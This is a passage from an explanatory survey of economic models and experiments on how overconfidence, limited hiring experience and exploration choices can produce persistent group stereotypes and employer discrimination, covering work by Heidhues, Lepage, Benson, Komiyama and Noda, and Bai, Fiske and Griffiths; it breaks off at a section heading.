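If v and w are equal, he concludes that discrimination lowers his group's results by half a point and raises the other group's by half a point. He attributes the other half point of his disappointment to bad luck. Correcting for the discrimination, he infers that a colleague from his own group whose results average 0 has an ability of 0.5, and that a competitor with the same results has an ability of −0.5. He therefore sees a one-point gap in ability between two equal groups. Heidhues and colleagues prove that his beliefs about abilities and discrimination would be the same if he also had to estimate the noise.

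| Noise variance of his own results (w) | Noise variance of the direct signals (v) | Discrimination he believes in | Error about his own group | Error about the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In the third row, the noise in his own results is a quarter of that in the second, and his errors about groups rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Clearer evidence about himself makes it harder to blame bad luck, so he blames discrimination more. In the 2019 version of the paper, Heidhues and colleagues infer that societies with more frequent or more objective evaluations should, other things being equal, be more prejudiced. Better evidence about discrimination reduces his errors about groups, as the last row shows.

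The result also holds in a variant of the model where the observer starts with an open mind about his ability but receives flattering signals of it, which he takes at face value. If the signals are too high by 1.5 on average and every noise variance is 1, he again overrates himself by 1 and misjudges discrimination by 0.5. Cutting the noise variance of his results to a quarter lowers his overconfidence to 0.83 but raises his error about discrimination to 0.67. Lower overconfidence can therefore go with more prejudice, and Heidhues and colleagues warn that a simple correlation between the two cannot test their theory.

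### The groups he distinguishes

If an observer never thinks in terms of groups and his luck is independent of other people's, he judges everyone else correctly and blames his disappointing results on chance. He starts to misjudge others when he asks whether groups receive different treatment.

Heidhues and colleagues illustrate this with a white man who at first divides people only by race. If there is no discrimination and all noise variances are 1, he underrates black men by 0.5. If he then also divides people by sex, he misjudges each kind of discrimination by 0.33, which raises his total error from 0.5 to 0.67. His two errors cancel for black men, whom he judges correctly, but he overrates white men by 0.67 and underrates black women by the same amount. If one of his groups contains only himself, he comes to believe in discrimination directed only at him, which the final version calls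 a "paranoid" view.

Merely asking whether women or immigrants get ahead through favouritism can therefore make this observer prejudiced. An observer without the false certainty could ask the same question and would eventually find that there was no favouritism.

The observer can start without any groups in mind if people's luck is connected. Suppose two teams compete, good luck for one is bad luck for the other, and neither has a lasting advantage. The observer does not know who is on which team, but he can work it out from whose results rise and fall with his own. Because he thinks he has been persistently unlucky, he infers that his teammates have been unlucky too and that his rivals have been lucky. If shared and individual luck vary equally, he overrates his teammates by 0.5, underrates his rivals by 0.5 and overestimates the effect of shared luck on each person by about 12%. He might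 eventually notice that his teammates keep doing worse than he thinks they deserve. In a 2023 version of the paper, Heidhues and colleagues suggest that he would then suspect discrimination before he doubted his own ability, since so many others also seem to do worse than they deserve.

### Exchanging one prejudice for another

The observer has a fixed amount of disappointment to explain, so a change in one explanation affects the others. Heidhues and colleagues call this bias substitution. Suppose the white man who divides people by both race and sex gets better evidence about sex discrimination, so that the noise variance of those signals falls from 1 to 0.25. His error about sex discrimination falls from 0.33 to 0.11, but his error about race discrimination rises from 0.33 to 0.44. He had judged black men correctly, and now he underrates them by 0.33. Equally good evidence about both kinds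 of discrimination would have halved all his errors.

A new competitor has a similar effect. Take three groups of equal size: poorer natives, richer natives and immigrants. A poorer native who sees himself as competing only with richer natives underrates them by 0.5. Once he also sees himself as competing with immigrants, he underrates each of the other two groups by 0.33 and overrates his own by 0.67 instead of 0.5. Heidhues and colleagues see this as a reason why politicians can unite a divided population by directing attention to an outside group.

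An observer can overrate another group more than his own. In one example, a kind of discrimination helps group 1, hurts group 3 and hurts group 2 twice as much as group 3. Members of group 3 overestimate this discrimination, so they conclude that group 2 achieved its results despite facing much more of it than they did. They overrate group 2 by one point and their own group by half a point.

Some information about others does not correct these errors. The long-run formula does not include the noise variance of other people's results, so more precise evidence of another group's success does not change the observer's opinion of its members. He has already attributed that success to favouritism.

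Getting to know individuals helps much more. Suppose he gets to know one member of the competing group well enough to learn that her ability is exactly 0. Only discrimination and luck can then explain her results, which become a second source of evidence about θ. If the noise variances are all 1, this halves the effective value of v, and his error about her whole group falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Ten such acquaintances would reduce it to 0.08, although a well-calibrated observer would treat ten people as a small sample of a large group.

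This result gives a new reason for the contact hypothesis, the psychologist Gordon Allport's proposal that contact between groups reduces prejudice. But it assumes that the observer judges his acquaintance accurately. It also doesn't explain why, in some studies, contact helped only when the two sides were cooperating. And bias substitution makes the observer's prejudices against unrelated groups grow.

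### What the evidence supports

Surveys support the prediction that groups disagree about discrimination. Heidhues and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 88% of black Americans and 54% of white Americans said the country needed to keep making changes to give black people equal rights. Among workers in science and technology, 77% of men and 43% of women thought women were treated fairly in promotion. Such surveys cannot show that overconfidence causes the disagreement, since people who suffer discrimination may simply see more of it.

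The theory also implies that, on average, people rate their own group higher relative to other groups than outsiders do. The economist Asaf Zussman's study of online car advertisements in Israel fits this prediction. Both Jewish and Arab buyers were more likely to reply to Jewish sellers, but the difference was larger among Jewish buyers. A study of economics journals by David Card and colleagues does not fit, because male and female referees favoured male authors about equally. Heidhues and colleagues concede that their theory cannot account for such results.

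The evidence on competition comes closer to identifying a cause. In an experiment by Victoria Esses and colleagues (1998), participants who were led to see an imaginary immigrant group as competitors judged the group more harshly. But older theories of group conflict predict the same result without assuming overconfidence.

The model's prediction of bias substitution is more distinctive. Fouka, Mazumder and Tabellini (2022) found that stereotyping of Irish and Italian immigrants declined in northern US cities when black Americans moved there during the Great Migration. This fits the prediction, but the newcomers may also have changed whom white residents regarded as outsiders, regardless of what those residents thought of their own abilities.

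These studies were not designed to test the model. Its authors know of no evidence on its prediction that people misjudge only the discrimination that affects them. A white male professor, for instance, might recognise discrimination by the police but not in academia. The authors also know of no direct test of its prediction that people think better of others who share more of their characteristics. The same economists had an earlier model of an overconfident learner, and Lorenz Goette and Marta Kozakiewicz confirmed its predictions in an experiment, but that model did not involve groups.

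The causation could also run the other way. Someone might inherit a fixed low opinion of a rival group from his parents, see its members do well, conclude that they benefit from favouritism, and therefore overrate himself. Researchers could look for two differences between him and the overconfident observer. Evidence about discrimination would not change his view of the rival group, but it would change the overconfident observer's. He would also overrate himself and the other members of his own group equally, while the overconfident observer in the two-group case overrates himself by 1 and the others in his group by 0.5.

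### Whether overconfidence ever yields

The model assumes that the observer never revises his opinion of himself. Heidhues and colleagues defend this assumption by citing studies of adults who remain overconfident about their work or job prospects after years of experience. These studies show that overconfidence fades slowly, if at all. That is also compatible with a prior that is strong but not dogmatic, so the studies do not establish that real people never revise their opinions of themselves.

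An observer who is nearly, but not completely, certain of his own ability eventually corrects his beliefs. Suppose his prior for his ability is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, he has no prior opinion about discrimination, and the noise variances are 1. Subtracting the average direct signal from his average result gives him an estimate of his ability with variance 2/t after t rounds. His remaining overconfidence is 200/(200 + t) on average, and his error about discrimination is half of that. Both fall by half after 200 rounds and then shrink towards zero. With a standard deviation of 0.01, halving them takes 20,000 rounds.

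A working life may not contain 200 independent results. Someone who learns how he is doing from an annual review gets about 40 results, which would reduce the first observer's overconfidence only from 1 to 0.83.

A short life also limits how much the observer's false certainty about his ability distorts his other beliefs. Heidhues and colleagues show that with one kind of discrimination, the early errors have the same sign as the long-run ones but are smaller. If he watches 100 other people, and his priors for their abilities and for discrimination are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then after 40 rounds he believes that discrimination lowers his group's results by 0.22 on average, and after 1,000 rounds by 0.48. He blames discrimination less at first because, given the other people's results, blaming it means believing that everyone in his group is abler than he expected. With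 several kinds of discrimination, the early errors can have the opposite sign to the later ones.

FernUni Schweiz's *The Evolution and Economic Consequences of Overconfidence* summarises a doctoral project that used controlled experiments to study why people fail to learn about themselves. Participants were more likely to revise their beliefs optimistically if they would not find out the truth soon and if the matter was important to their self-image. Beliefs about one's own general ability meet both conditions better than most other beliefs do.

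### Misjudged ability and the value of effort

The same project found that overconfidence can also lead people to misjudge how productive effort is. In a theoretical paper from December 2025, *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, Echenique and Li consider false certainty about somebody else's ability. Their example has two identical students, Alice and Bob. The school and the job market are certain that Alice is less talented than she is and that Bob is more talented than he is, but they are open-minded about how productive each student's effort is. When Alice does better than expected, they conclude that her effort is more productive than they had thought, and when Bob does worse, they conclude that effort does little for him.

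The school also decides how closely to assess each student, and closer assessment makes effort more worthwhile for the student. It assesses Alice more closely because it thinks her effort is more productive, so she works harder.

The size of the effect depends on the school's costs and aims. Suppose that results depend on ability plus productivity times effort, and that true productivity is 1. A school that believes productivity is β assesses at intensity h = β²/2, and a student who knows the truth then makes an effort of h. The school expects effort to add hβ² to results, but it actually adds h. If the school overrates ability by Δ, its expectations match the results when

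Δ + hβ² = h, which gives β⁴ − β² + 2Δ = 0

If the school underrates Alice by 0.1, its belief about her productivity settles at 1.08. If it overrates Bob by 0.1 and starts near the truth, its belief about his productivity settles at 0.85. Alice then works about 60% harder than Bob, but the school thinks she works twice as hard.

Echenique and Li prove that underrating a student leads to a single stable belief, because closer assessment limits the error. Overrating a student, however, can start a spiral in which a lower opinion of his effort leads to looser assessment, less effort and a still lower opinion. In this example, if the school overrates Bob by more than 0.125, its belief about his productivity falls to the lowest value it had thought possible.

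Closer assessment reduces the errors in this case. Effort then accounts for more of the result, so a smaller mistake about productivity is enough to explain the same surprise. More precise results increased the errors of the observer who overrated himself, because he also had to reconcile them with direct signals of discrimination.

If employers pay only for ability, Alice works harder than Bob and earns less. If they also pay for effort, she may earn as much as he does or more, while the stereotype about her talent remains. Echenique and Li offer this as a possible explanation for narrowing gaps between men and women in science and technology. The school would find such a stereotype hard to detect. At 1.08 for Alice and 0.85 for Bob, both students' average results are exactly what the school expects, so it has no reason to question its opinion of either student's talent.

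## Employers who stop hiring from a group

The observer who overrated himself kept seeing results from every group. An employer sees how well people work only if she hires them, so if she stops hiring from a group, she can stay wrong about it even if her prior rules nothing out and her model of the data is correct.

### One bad hire

Suppose an employer knows that workers from group A are worth 100 to her on average. Her prior for group B's mean is normal, centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Workers vary around their group's mean with a standard deviation of 15. She cannot tell applicants from the same group apart, and she hires one worker at a time. Her first hire from B turns out to be worth 70.

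Her prior counts for 15²/10² = 2.25 workers, so her new estimate of B's mean is

(2.25 × 100 + 70)/3.25 = 90.8

with a standard deviation of 8.3. This is a correct update, and it leaves a 13% chance that B's mean is above 100. But if she thinks only about the next hire, she will choose someone from A, who is worth 100. That hire teaches her nothing about B, so she makes the same choice the next time, and her estimate stays at 90.8 for ever. If she had kept hiring from B, and the next 20 workers had averaged 100, her estimate would have risen to 98.7.

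Suppose B's true mean is 100, and each employer keeps hiring from B only while her hires from the group average at least 100. Half of these employers stop after the first hire, 82% have stopped by the tenth and 94% by the hundredth. Chance eventually pushes every employer's average below 100, so they all stop. Those who stop late estimate B's mean almost correctly, but those who stop early can be far off. Even if B's mean were 103, about three quarters of the employers would permanently stop hiring from B, although it would be the better group.

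An employer who overestimates a group keeps hiring from it, and so corrects her mistake. If the first hire had been worth 130, her estimate would have been 109.2, she would have hired from B again, and the later hires would have brought the estimate down.

### Looking further ahead

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler repeatedly chooses among machines whose average payouts he does not know. With each play he earns money and learns about that machine, but the machine that looks best now may not be the one most worth learning about. In the employer's case, group A is a machine whose average payout is known.

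A forward-looking employer counts what he will learn as part of the value of a hire. With both estimates at 100, he prefers to start with B, since he can keep hiring from B if it proves better and drop it if it proves worse. After a poor first hire, he compares what he might lose from a further trial with what he might gain. In the table, he plans a trial of fixed length and then settles on whichever group looks better.

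| Worth of the first hire from B | Estimate of B's mean | Expected loss on the next hire from B | Later hires needed before a trial pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 98.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 85 | 95.4 | 4.6 | 18 |
| 70 | 90.8 | 9.2 | 200 |

In the last row, the best trial is four more hires from B, which loses him 37 points on average and has a 7% chance of lifting his estimate above 100. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the trial adds only 0.18 points to the value of each later hire. He could do a little better by ending the trial early if it went badly. But even if one more hire would reveal B's mean exactly, that knowledge would add only 0.56 points per later hire, so he should stop hiring from B if he has fewer than 17 hires still to make.

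A patient employer will therefore keep hiring from B after a mildly disappointing start, but he may still stop for good after a bad one. He stops knowing that he may be wrong, because he expects finding out to cost him more than he would gain. He does not take into account the loss to members of B, who no longer get the jobs.

### A market of employers who learn from their own hires

The economist Louis-Pierre Lepage built a model of a labour market made up of such employers. In *Experience-Based Discrimination* (2024), he argues that good experiences with a group lead employers to hire more from it, which corrects any excess optimism, while bad experiences lead them to hire less, which preserves pessimism. An earlier version, *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market* (2020), sets out the mathematics. Employers know the productivity of group A, start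 with an unbiased normal prior for group B, and hire one worker each period. They look ahead, and they learn about B only from their own hires.

Wages are the main addition to the bandit problem. An employer who puts B's mean at 90.8 will still hire from B if its members' wages are at least 9.2 points lower than A's. B's wage settles at the level where just enough employers want to hire from B to employ the whole group, so it depends on the least optimistic of those employers. These employers keep hiring from B, and their beliefs converge to the truth. The others hire from A and keep the low estimate they had when they stopped hiring from B. In the long run, the share of employers who underestimate B equals A's share of the workforce. If B makes up a quarter of workers, three quarters of employers end up underestimating it, and B's wage can stay below what its members produce.

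Nobody in the model dislikes B, and the two groups are equally productive. But to an outside observer, an employer who had bad luck with B looks the same as a prejudiced one, since both hire from B only at a lower wage. Lepage's results therefore resemble those of Becker's model, in which employers dislike a group.

Aigner and Cain expected competitors who judge a group correctly to drive out employers who underrate it. Lepage's *Online Appendix for "Experience-based Discrimination"* simulates 10,000 employers over 1,000 periods. In each period, 2% of employers leave the market, and those who avoid group B are 15% more likely to leave than the rest. New employers with unbiased priors replace them. The wage gap shrinks as more employers leave but does not disappear, because the new employers also learn from a few hires and some are unlucky. The advantage of hiring from B is small because B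 is a quarter of the workforce and wages are about 60% of costs. In *The Persistence of Discrimination Under Competition*, Etienne also answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether competition eliminates discrimination when firms learn from their own hires.

### A labour market for puzzle solvers

Lepage tested the mechanism in an online experiment. Workers solved puzzles by finding the two letters that differed between two blocks of characters. Participants acting as employers then made one hire in each of 15 rounds, choosing between group A, with 150 workers, and group B, with 50. In five rounds drawn at random, they earned 220 credits, about four cents, for every puzzle their hire had solved. They also earned money for accurate estimates of group B's mean. Group A's mean was nine puzzles.

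The main treatment had 297 employers. When a hire from B solved more than nine puzzles, the employer made about 0.7 more later hires from B, and when the hire solved fewer than nine, the employer made about 0.6 fewer. Employers made about five later hires from B on average, so one hire's result had a sizeable effect. The effect weakened as an employer gained experience with the group.

To isolate the effect of being able to stop, Lepage had 135 other employers hire from B in every round. In the main treatment, a bad hire from B lowered the employer's final estimate of the group's mean by 0.56 puzzles. The drop was 0.41 puzzles smaller among employers who had to keep hiring from B, so most of it came from employers' later choices about whether to hire from the group.

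Unlike the Bayesian employers in the model, Lepage's employers overreacted in 39% of the reports he could check, moving their estimates too far in the direction of the results they saw. For example, someone who expected nine puzzles might see an average of eight and then estimate seven. This overreaction makes an employer more likely to stop hiring from a group after one bad hire. Lepage also excluded participants who never revised their estimates or regularly revised them in the wrong direction, so the results describe people who do learn from a sample and cannot show how common dogmatic employers are.

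### Managers at a large retailer

A puzzle experiment lasts about 15 minutes and has small stakes. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) looked for the same pattern in the personnel records of a retailer with over 4,000 stores, one of the largest employers in the United States. Department managers there choose their own staff. Using records from February 2009 to October 2016, Benson and Lepage followed 7,615 managers from their first hire at the firm, and the 138,323 black and white workers they hired. The median manager made seven hires.

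Benson and Lepage could not observe what managers believed, so they used how long new hires stayed instead. They counted a hire who quit or was dismissed within three months as a bad experience, and one who stayed in the position for a year as a good one. Retention matters because replacing staff is expensive and workers who stay longer sell more. Black and white hires had similar outcomes. Within three months, 21% of black hires and 19% of white hires had quit or been dismissed, while 9% of black hires and 11% of white hires stayed for a year.

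Managers in different stores see different applicants, so Benson and Lepage compared managers within the same store, and allowed for the month and year and for the age, sex and hours of the people hired. Applicants at this firm enter a common pool rather than applying to a particular manager. The personnel office draws up a shortlist from the pool, and the manager interviews and decides. After accounting for store and time, Benson and Lepage treat early departures among a manager's first black hires as a matter of luck.

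Managers whose first black hires all left early hired about 14% fewer black workers than other managers over their next three rounds of hiring, and about 5% fewer over the three rounds after that. These six rounds took 12 to 15 months. In the first round after the bad start, 33% of these managers hired a black worker, about 15 percentage points fewer than among the others. After 12 rounds, or about two and a half years, the share who had hired any black worker since the first experience was still five points lower. Neither a good first experience with black workers nor a bad one with white workers had a lasting effect.

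Benson and Lepage estimate that first experiences alone reduced later black hiring by 7.3%, or about 1,000 hires a year across the firm. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, though more than 90% of the estimates from resampled data showed a reduction. The evidence that hiring drops after a bad start is stronger than the evidence for the size of the firm-wide reduction.

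Later experiences mattered too, but for less time. When a manager's latest black hires left early, the black share of the next round fell by 3.5 percentage points compared with the same manager's usual hiring. The effect had mostly disappeared after three rounds, or about seven and a half months. Unlike the short-sighted employer, who stopped for good after her first hire, most managers went on hiring black workers. They interviewed the people on their shortlists, and some black applicants were good enough to be hired despite a low opinion of the group. After managers had bad experiences with black hires, their later black hires were less likely to leave early, which suggests that the managers had raised their hiring standards for black applicants.

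One early departure is weak evidence about a group, so a large response implies a weak prior. Suppose a manager expects 20% of black hires to leave early, with a prior equivalent to five pseudo-observations. A single early departure raises the expected rate to 33%. With a prior equivalent to 100 pseudo-observations, the rate rises only to 20.8%. Consistent with experienced managers having stronger priors, the effect of a bad first experience was about a third as large among managers who had hired at the firm before 2009, a difference significant at the 10% level. Benson and Lepage do not claim that managers update as Bayesians. Stereotyping would also make a manager infer too much from one black hire, and a bad experience might change the manager's preferences as well as beliefs.

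### Other explanations for the managers' behaviour

Benson and Lepage argue that prejudice doesn't explain this pattern, though they don't deny that some managers were prejudiced. If black hires had left because prejudiced managers treated them badly, those managers should have kept having bad experiences with black hires. In the data, a bad experience made the next one less likely. Prejudiced managers should also have taken longer to hire their first black worker, but the managers who took longer than expected were no more likely to see that worker leave early. A fixed prejudice also would not fade within a few rounds.

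How black workers had fared in a department before a new manager arrived did not predict the race of that manager's first hires, which suggests that the department was not the source of the trouble. Other managers' bad experiences in the same store had almost no effect on a manager's own hiring. Managers' earlier experience still seems to have affected their hiring after they moved to another store, although that estimate rests on 977 rounds of hiring and could be due to chance.

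Referrals are a third possibility. If good workers recommend friends of the same race, a good black hire should lead to more black hires, and this effect should last at least as long as the effect of a bad hire. The records show the reverse. Interviews with managers also suggested that new hires rarely knew anyone already at the store.

It is unclear what the managers learned. A manager whose first black hires leave may conclude that black workers are risky to hire, or that she is bad at choosing them. Benson and Lepage think the second explanation is less likely, because managers who discovered they were good at choosing black workers should then have hired more of them for as long as the other managers hired fewer.

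### Firms that share what they learn

If each employer draws conclusions from a few hires, pooling everyone's results looks like the cure. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show that pooling can fail too. In their model, firms take turns to hire one worker each, and every firm sees the record of all earlier hires. Applicants come with observable characteristics, such as test scores or letters of recommendation. A worker's skill depends on these characteristics in a way that the firms have to learn from the record:

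skill = characteristics × weights for the worker's group + noise

The true weights are the same for both groups, but firms do not know this and estimate each group's weights separately. Separate estimates make sense because a recommendation letter may mean different things for men and women if referees write about them differently. Each firm then hires the applicant with the highest predicted skill. Firms in the model use a standard regression instead of a prior, but Komiyama and Noda expect essentially the same results for Bayesian firms.

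Suppose the first few minority hires do badly by chance, so all firms underestimate how much skill a characteristic predicts in minority applicants. Whether the mistake lasts depends on how many majority applicants compete for each job. For example, suppose the characteristic has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and each point is worth one unit of skill in both groups. Firms know this for majority applicants but believe a point is worth only 0.3 units for minority applicants. If one applicant comes from each group, the minority applicant looks better about 16% of the time, because the majority applicant is sometimes weak. Those hires soon correct the estimate. If ten majority applicants compete with one minority applicant, the best of the ten is almost never weak, and the minority applicant wins about once in 400,000 jobs. The estimate then stays too low because firms almost never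 hire the minority applicants whose performance would correct it.

Komiyama and Noda prove that with one applicant from each group, the total skill lost through hiring the less skilled applicant grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, so the average loss per firm goes to zero. But if the number of majority applicants per job exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of firms, which is about 10 for a thousand firms and 20 for a million, there is a substantial chance that no firm ever hires from the minority again, an outcome they call perpetual underestimation. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of firms.

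Some evidence suggests that group size matters outside the model. In stores where the local black population was relatively small, a bad first experience cut black hiring by 46% over the next three rounds, against 13% elsewhere. These estimates are noisy, and the difference between the areas over nine rounds was significant only at the 10% level. In Lepage's experiment, 152 employers saw two groups of 50 workers each instead of a large and a small group. A bad first hire from B increased the employer's final error by 0.68 puzzles in the main treatment but by only about 0.07 when the groups were equal in size, although this difference also fell just short of the usual significance level.

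### Paying firms to explore

A firm that experiments by hiring from a neglected group bears any loss itself, while every later firm can use the result. In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms therefore have too little reason to experiment, and a subsidy can give them enough. Their subsidy uses the upper confidence bound, a method from the study of bandit problems. For each applicant, the government calculates the highest skill that is still plausible given the data, and pays a firm that hires the applicant the difference between that and the best estimate of their skill. The firm then does best by hiring the applicant with the highest plausible skill.

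For the employer whose estimate for B is 90.8, the upper bound is 107.4 if "plausible" means within two standard deviations, so the subsidy is 16.6 points. With the subsidy, a hire from B is worth more to her than the 100 she can get from A. After 20 further hires who average 100, her estimate is 98.7 with a standard deviation of 3.1, and the subsidy falls to 6.2. The subsidy depends on how little firms know about a group, not on which group it is, so majority applicants would also get it if firms knew little about them.

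Under this rule no group stays underestimated, and the total loss and the total subsidy both grow roughly with the square root of the number of firms. But the payments never end completely, so Komiyama and Noda propose a hybrid that stops the subsidy once the gap between the bound and the estimate is small compared with the variation among applicants. After that, some applicants from an underrated group will still look best, and hiring them provides more data about the group. The total loss is of the same order as under the permanent subsidy, but the total subsidy hardly grows with the number of firms. In their simulations the hybrid did slightly better, probably because it made firms experiment less with the minority.

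In a cruder version, Lepage paid 148 employers a bonus worth two puzzles each time they hired from B. Whether a hire was good or bad then no longer predicted later hiring from the group. With the bonus, employers could afford to hire from B again after a bad hire and find out whether it was typical.

A firm can also use the same idea in its own screening. According to Komiyama and Noda, *Hiring as Exploration*, by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, found that an algorithm of this type improved both the quality and the diversity of the applicants chosen for interview.

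### Interview rules

Subsidies are hard to introduce, so Komiyama and Noda also study the Rooney Rule. The rule is named after Dan Rooney, who chaired the diversity committee of America's National Football League, and it originally required teams to interview ethnic-minority candidates for head coach and other senior jobs. In the model, a firm picks two finalists based on the applicants' characteristics, learns more about each in an interview, and then hires one. Without the rule, both finalists usually come from the majority, so underestimated minority candidates rarely get a chance to do better than expected. If one finalist must come from the minority, that person will sometimes interview well enough to be hired despite the firm's low estimate. The rule works well only if interviews are informative.

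The rule also causes losses that accumulate for as long as it is in force. With ten majority applicants and two from the minority, the second-best majority applicant will often be better than the best minority one, even when firms judge everybody correctly. The rule then keeps the better applicant out of the interview. In a simulation of 1,000 firms, Komiyama and Noda dropped the rule after the first 100. The total loss was lower than under a permanent rule or no rule, and hiring was fairer than with no rule. They conclude that affirmative action should be temporary when lack of data is the problem. A government would have to judge when there is enough data, and their conclusion also assumes that the groups are equal to begin with.

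### Better information about individuals

Under Phelps's formula, an employer who believes the mean is 100 for group A and 90.8 for group B, and whose test has a reliability of 0.5, requires an applicant from B to score 9.2 points higher than one from A. If the reliability is 0.9, she requires a lead of about one point. A more reliable test therefore leads her to hire some members of B, whose work can then correct her estimate of B's mean.

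The extent of this effect is disputed. Benson and Lepage suggest that more testing before hiring would reduce the influence of a manager's own experiences. But in the appendix to his 2024 paper, Lepage adds a noisy individual signal to his model and finds that the mechanism still operates. Employers who have had bad luck with hires from B underestimate B's members at each test score, and those whose beliefs fall below the cutoff still avoid the group. A more accurate signal reduces the error, but employers still have the same reason to stop learning.

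In Komiyama and Noda's model, firms see every applicant's characteristics perfectly but must learn from past hires what those characteristics predict in each group. More detail about a minority applicant does not help if firms have hired too few people like her to interpret it. A firm would learn faster if it assumed that the same score means the same thing in both groups, and in this model the assumption would be correct. But if referees or examiners treat the groups differently, the assumption would build that difference into every prediction.

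Information about the group addresses the mistaken belief directly. Each store has four or five department managers, and Benson and Lepage calculate that pooling the managers' first experiences with black workers would reduce the chance that they are all bad from 20–25% to less than 1%. This would help only if the managers believed the pooled figures. In the online experiment in *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022), employers' response to accurate figures on the productivity of black and white workers depended on their implicit biases.

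## Four identical groups in a fictional city

In a game, the experimenter sets how good each group is and can ask the players for their estimates. Personnel records can't show whether two groups of workers are equally good, or what managers believe about them. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) uses a game set in the fictional Toma City, whose inhabitants belong to four groups called Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. The player runs a small business and picks a helper from one of the groups in each of 40 rounds. A good helper earns the player one point, worth a cent, and a bad one earns nothing. In the main version, members of every group are good helpers 90% of the time, but the players do not know this.

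Employers in the bandit models stopped hiring from a group after a bad hire. A player in Toma City can underrate a group without having had a bad experience with it, because someone who finds good helpers in one group has little reason to try another.

### Thompson sampling

Bai and colleagues first simulated players who follow Thompson sampling, a 1933 rule for bandit problems that chooses each group with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. Each simulated player keeps a beta distribution for each group's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the group with the highest draw. Draws for a well-known group all fall near its average, while draws for a little-known group can fall anywhere on the scale, so a little-known group occasionally has the highest draw and gets a trial.

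The learner starts with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior for every group. Suppose it picks a Tufa first, and the Tufa is a good helper. The belief about Tufas becomes Beta(2, 1), which has density 2x at rate x. The chance that the draws for the other three groups all fall below x is x³, so the probability that Tufas get the highest draw in the next round is the integral of 2x × x³ from 0 to 1, which is 2/5. The table shows how this probability changes with the results while the learner has met nobody from the other groups.

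| Tufas met so far | Belief about Tufas | Estimated success rate | Chance of picking a Tufa next | Chance for each other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 good | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 good | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 good, 1 bad | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 20% | 27% |
| 1 bad | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 10% | 30% |
| 18 good, 2 bad | Beta(19, 3) | 0.86 | 66% | 11% |

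After trying one good and one bad Tufa, the learner has the same estimate for Tufas as for an untried group, but it is less likely to pick a Tufa because it is less uncertain about them. Since 90% of helpers are good, the first group the learner tries usually does well, and the learner tends to go back to it.

Bai and colleagues simulated 50 players over 40 rounds. These players met one group much more often than the others and estimated that its success rate was higher. Simulated players who picked groups at random estimated all four rates more accurately.

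The learner's estimate of 0.5 for an untried group reflects ignorance more than a low opinion. Its standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.07 for the Tufas, who had 18 good and 2 bad helpers. The gap between the two estimates also depends on the assumption that one group's results carry no information about another's. If the learner had started with a 50% probability that all four groups have the same rate, it would have estimated 0.68 for an untried group after seeing the same 20 Tufas. If it had been certain that the groups were alike, it would have estimated 0.86 for all of them.

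### Players who chose and players who did not

Experiment 1 had 399 participants in eight conditions. The most important comparison involves 100 of them, who had heard nothing about the groups and were in a city where every group succeeded 90% of the time. Of these, 55 chose their own helpers. For the other 45, the program randomly picked ten helpers from each group. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would earn them a point.

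People who chose for themselves met their favourite group 22 times on average and the others 10, 7 and 5 times. These averages add up to 44, although there were only 40 rounds, and the paper does not explain why. Experiment 2 repeated the comparison with 2,005 people, about 500 in each of four conditions, and the corresponding averages were 20, 10, 8 and 6.

Experiment 2 also tested whether the act of choosing was responsible. Some participants only watched another player's sequence of helpers and results. Others watched another player's choices with the results in a random order.

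| Experiment | Condition | People | Estimates for the four groups, highest first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose for themselves | 55 | 86, 67, 57, 42 | 44 |
| 1 | Random encounters | 45 | 93, 88, 83, 76 | 17 |
| 2 | Chose for themselves | 502 | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 32 |
| 2 | Watched another player's choices and results | 500 | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 35 |
| 2 | Watched another player's choices, results shuffled | 501 | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 32 |
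| 2 | Random encounters | 502 | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 22 |

People who only watched were at least as biased as those who chose, and slightly more biased by the paper's measure of how spread out a person's four estimates were (p = 0.037). A Bayesian would expect watchers and players to reach the same posterior, because a player's choices depend only on results that the watcher has also seen. Shuffling the results reduced the bias, but about 70% of the excess over random encounters remained. Most of the bias therefore came from seeing many members of one group and few of the others, and a smaller part came from players abandoning groups after bad results.

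The gaps in the table overstate the bias because Bai and colleagues sorted each person's groups before averaging. They say they sorted by number of encounters, but people with random encounters met every group ten times, so in that condition they must have sorted by the estimates themselves. Sorting produces a gap even if nobody is biased. If someone sees ten members of each of four groups, and each member succeeds 90% of the time, the luckiest group will succeed about 98% of the time on average and the unluckiest about 80%. This 18-point gap is close to the 17 points for random encounters in Experiment 1. The effect of choosing is therefore the gap among people who chose minus the gap among people with random encounters, which is 27 points in Experiment 1 and only 10 in the much larger Experiment 2. Sorting also exaggerates differences in the number of encounters, since a player who picked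 at random every time would meet the four groups about 13, 11, 9 and 7 times after sorting.

The high success rate matters too. When the four groups succeeded 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the time, people who chose for themselves did not give significantly more spread-out estimates than people with random encounters. Because the groups really differed, players could find the best one quickly.

Another version of Experiment 1 gave players a prior by having them read descriptions of the groups before the game, including that Rekus were wealthy and very generous and that Wekis were poor and uninterested in other people. These players' final estimates differed even more between groups than those of players who had read nothing. The favorable description of the Rekus fit their 90% success rate, but the Wekis also succeeded 90% of the time.

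### Slow learning and no learning

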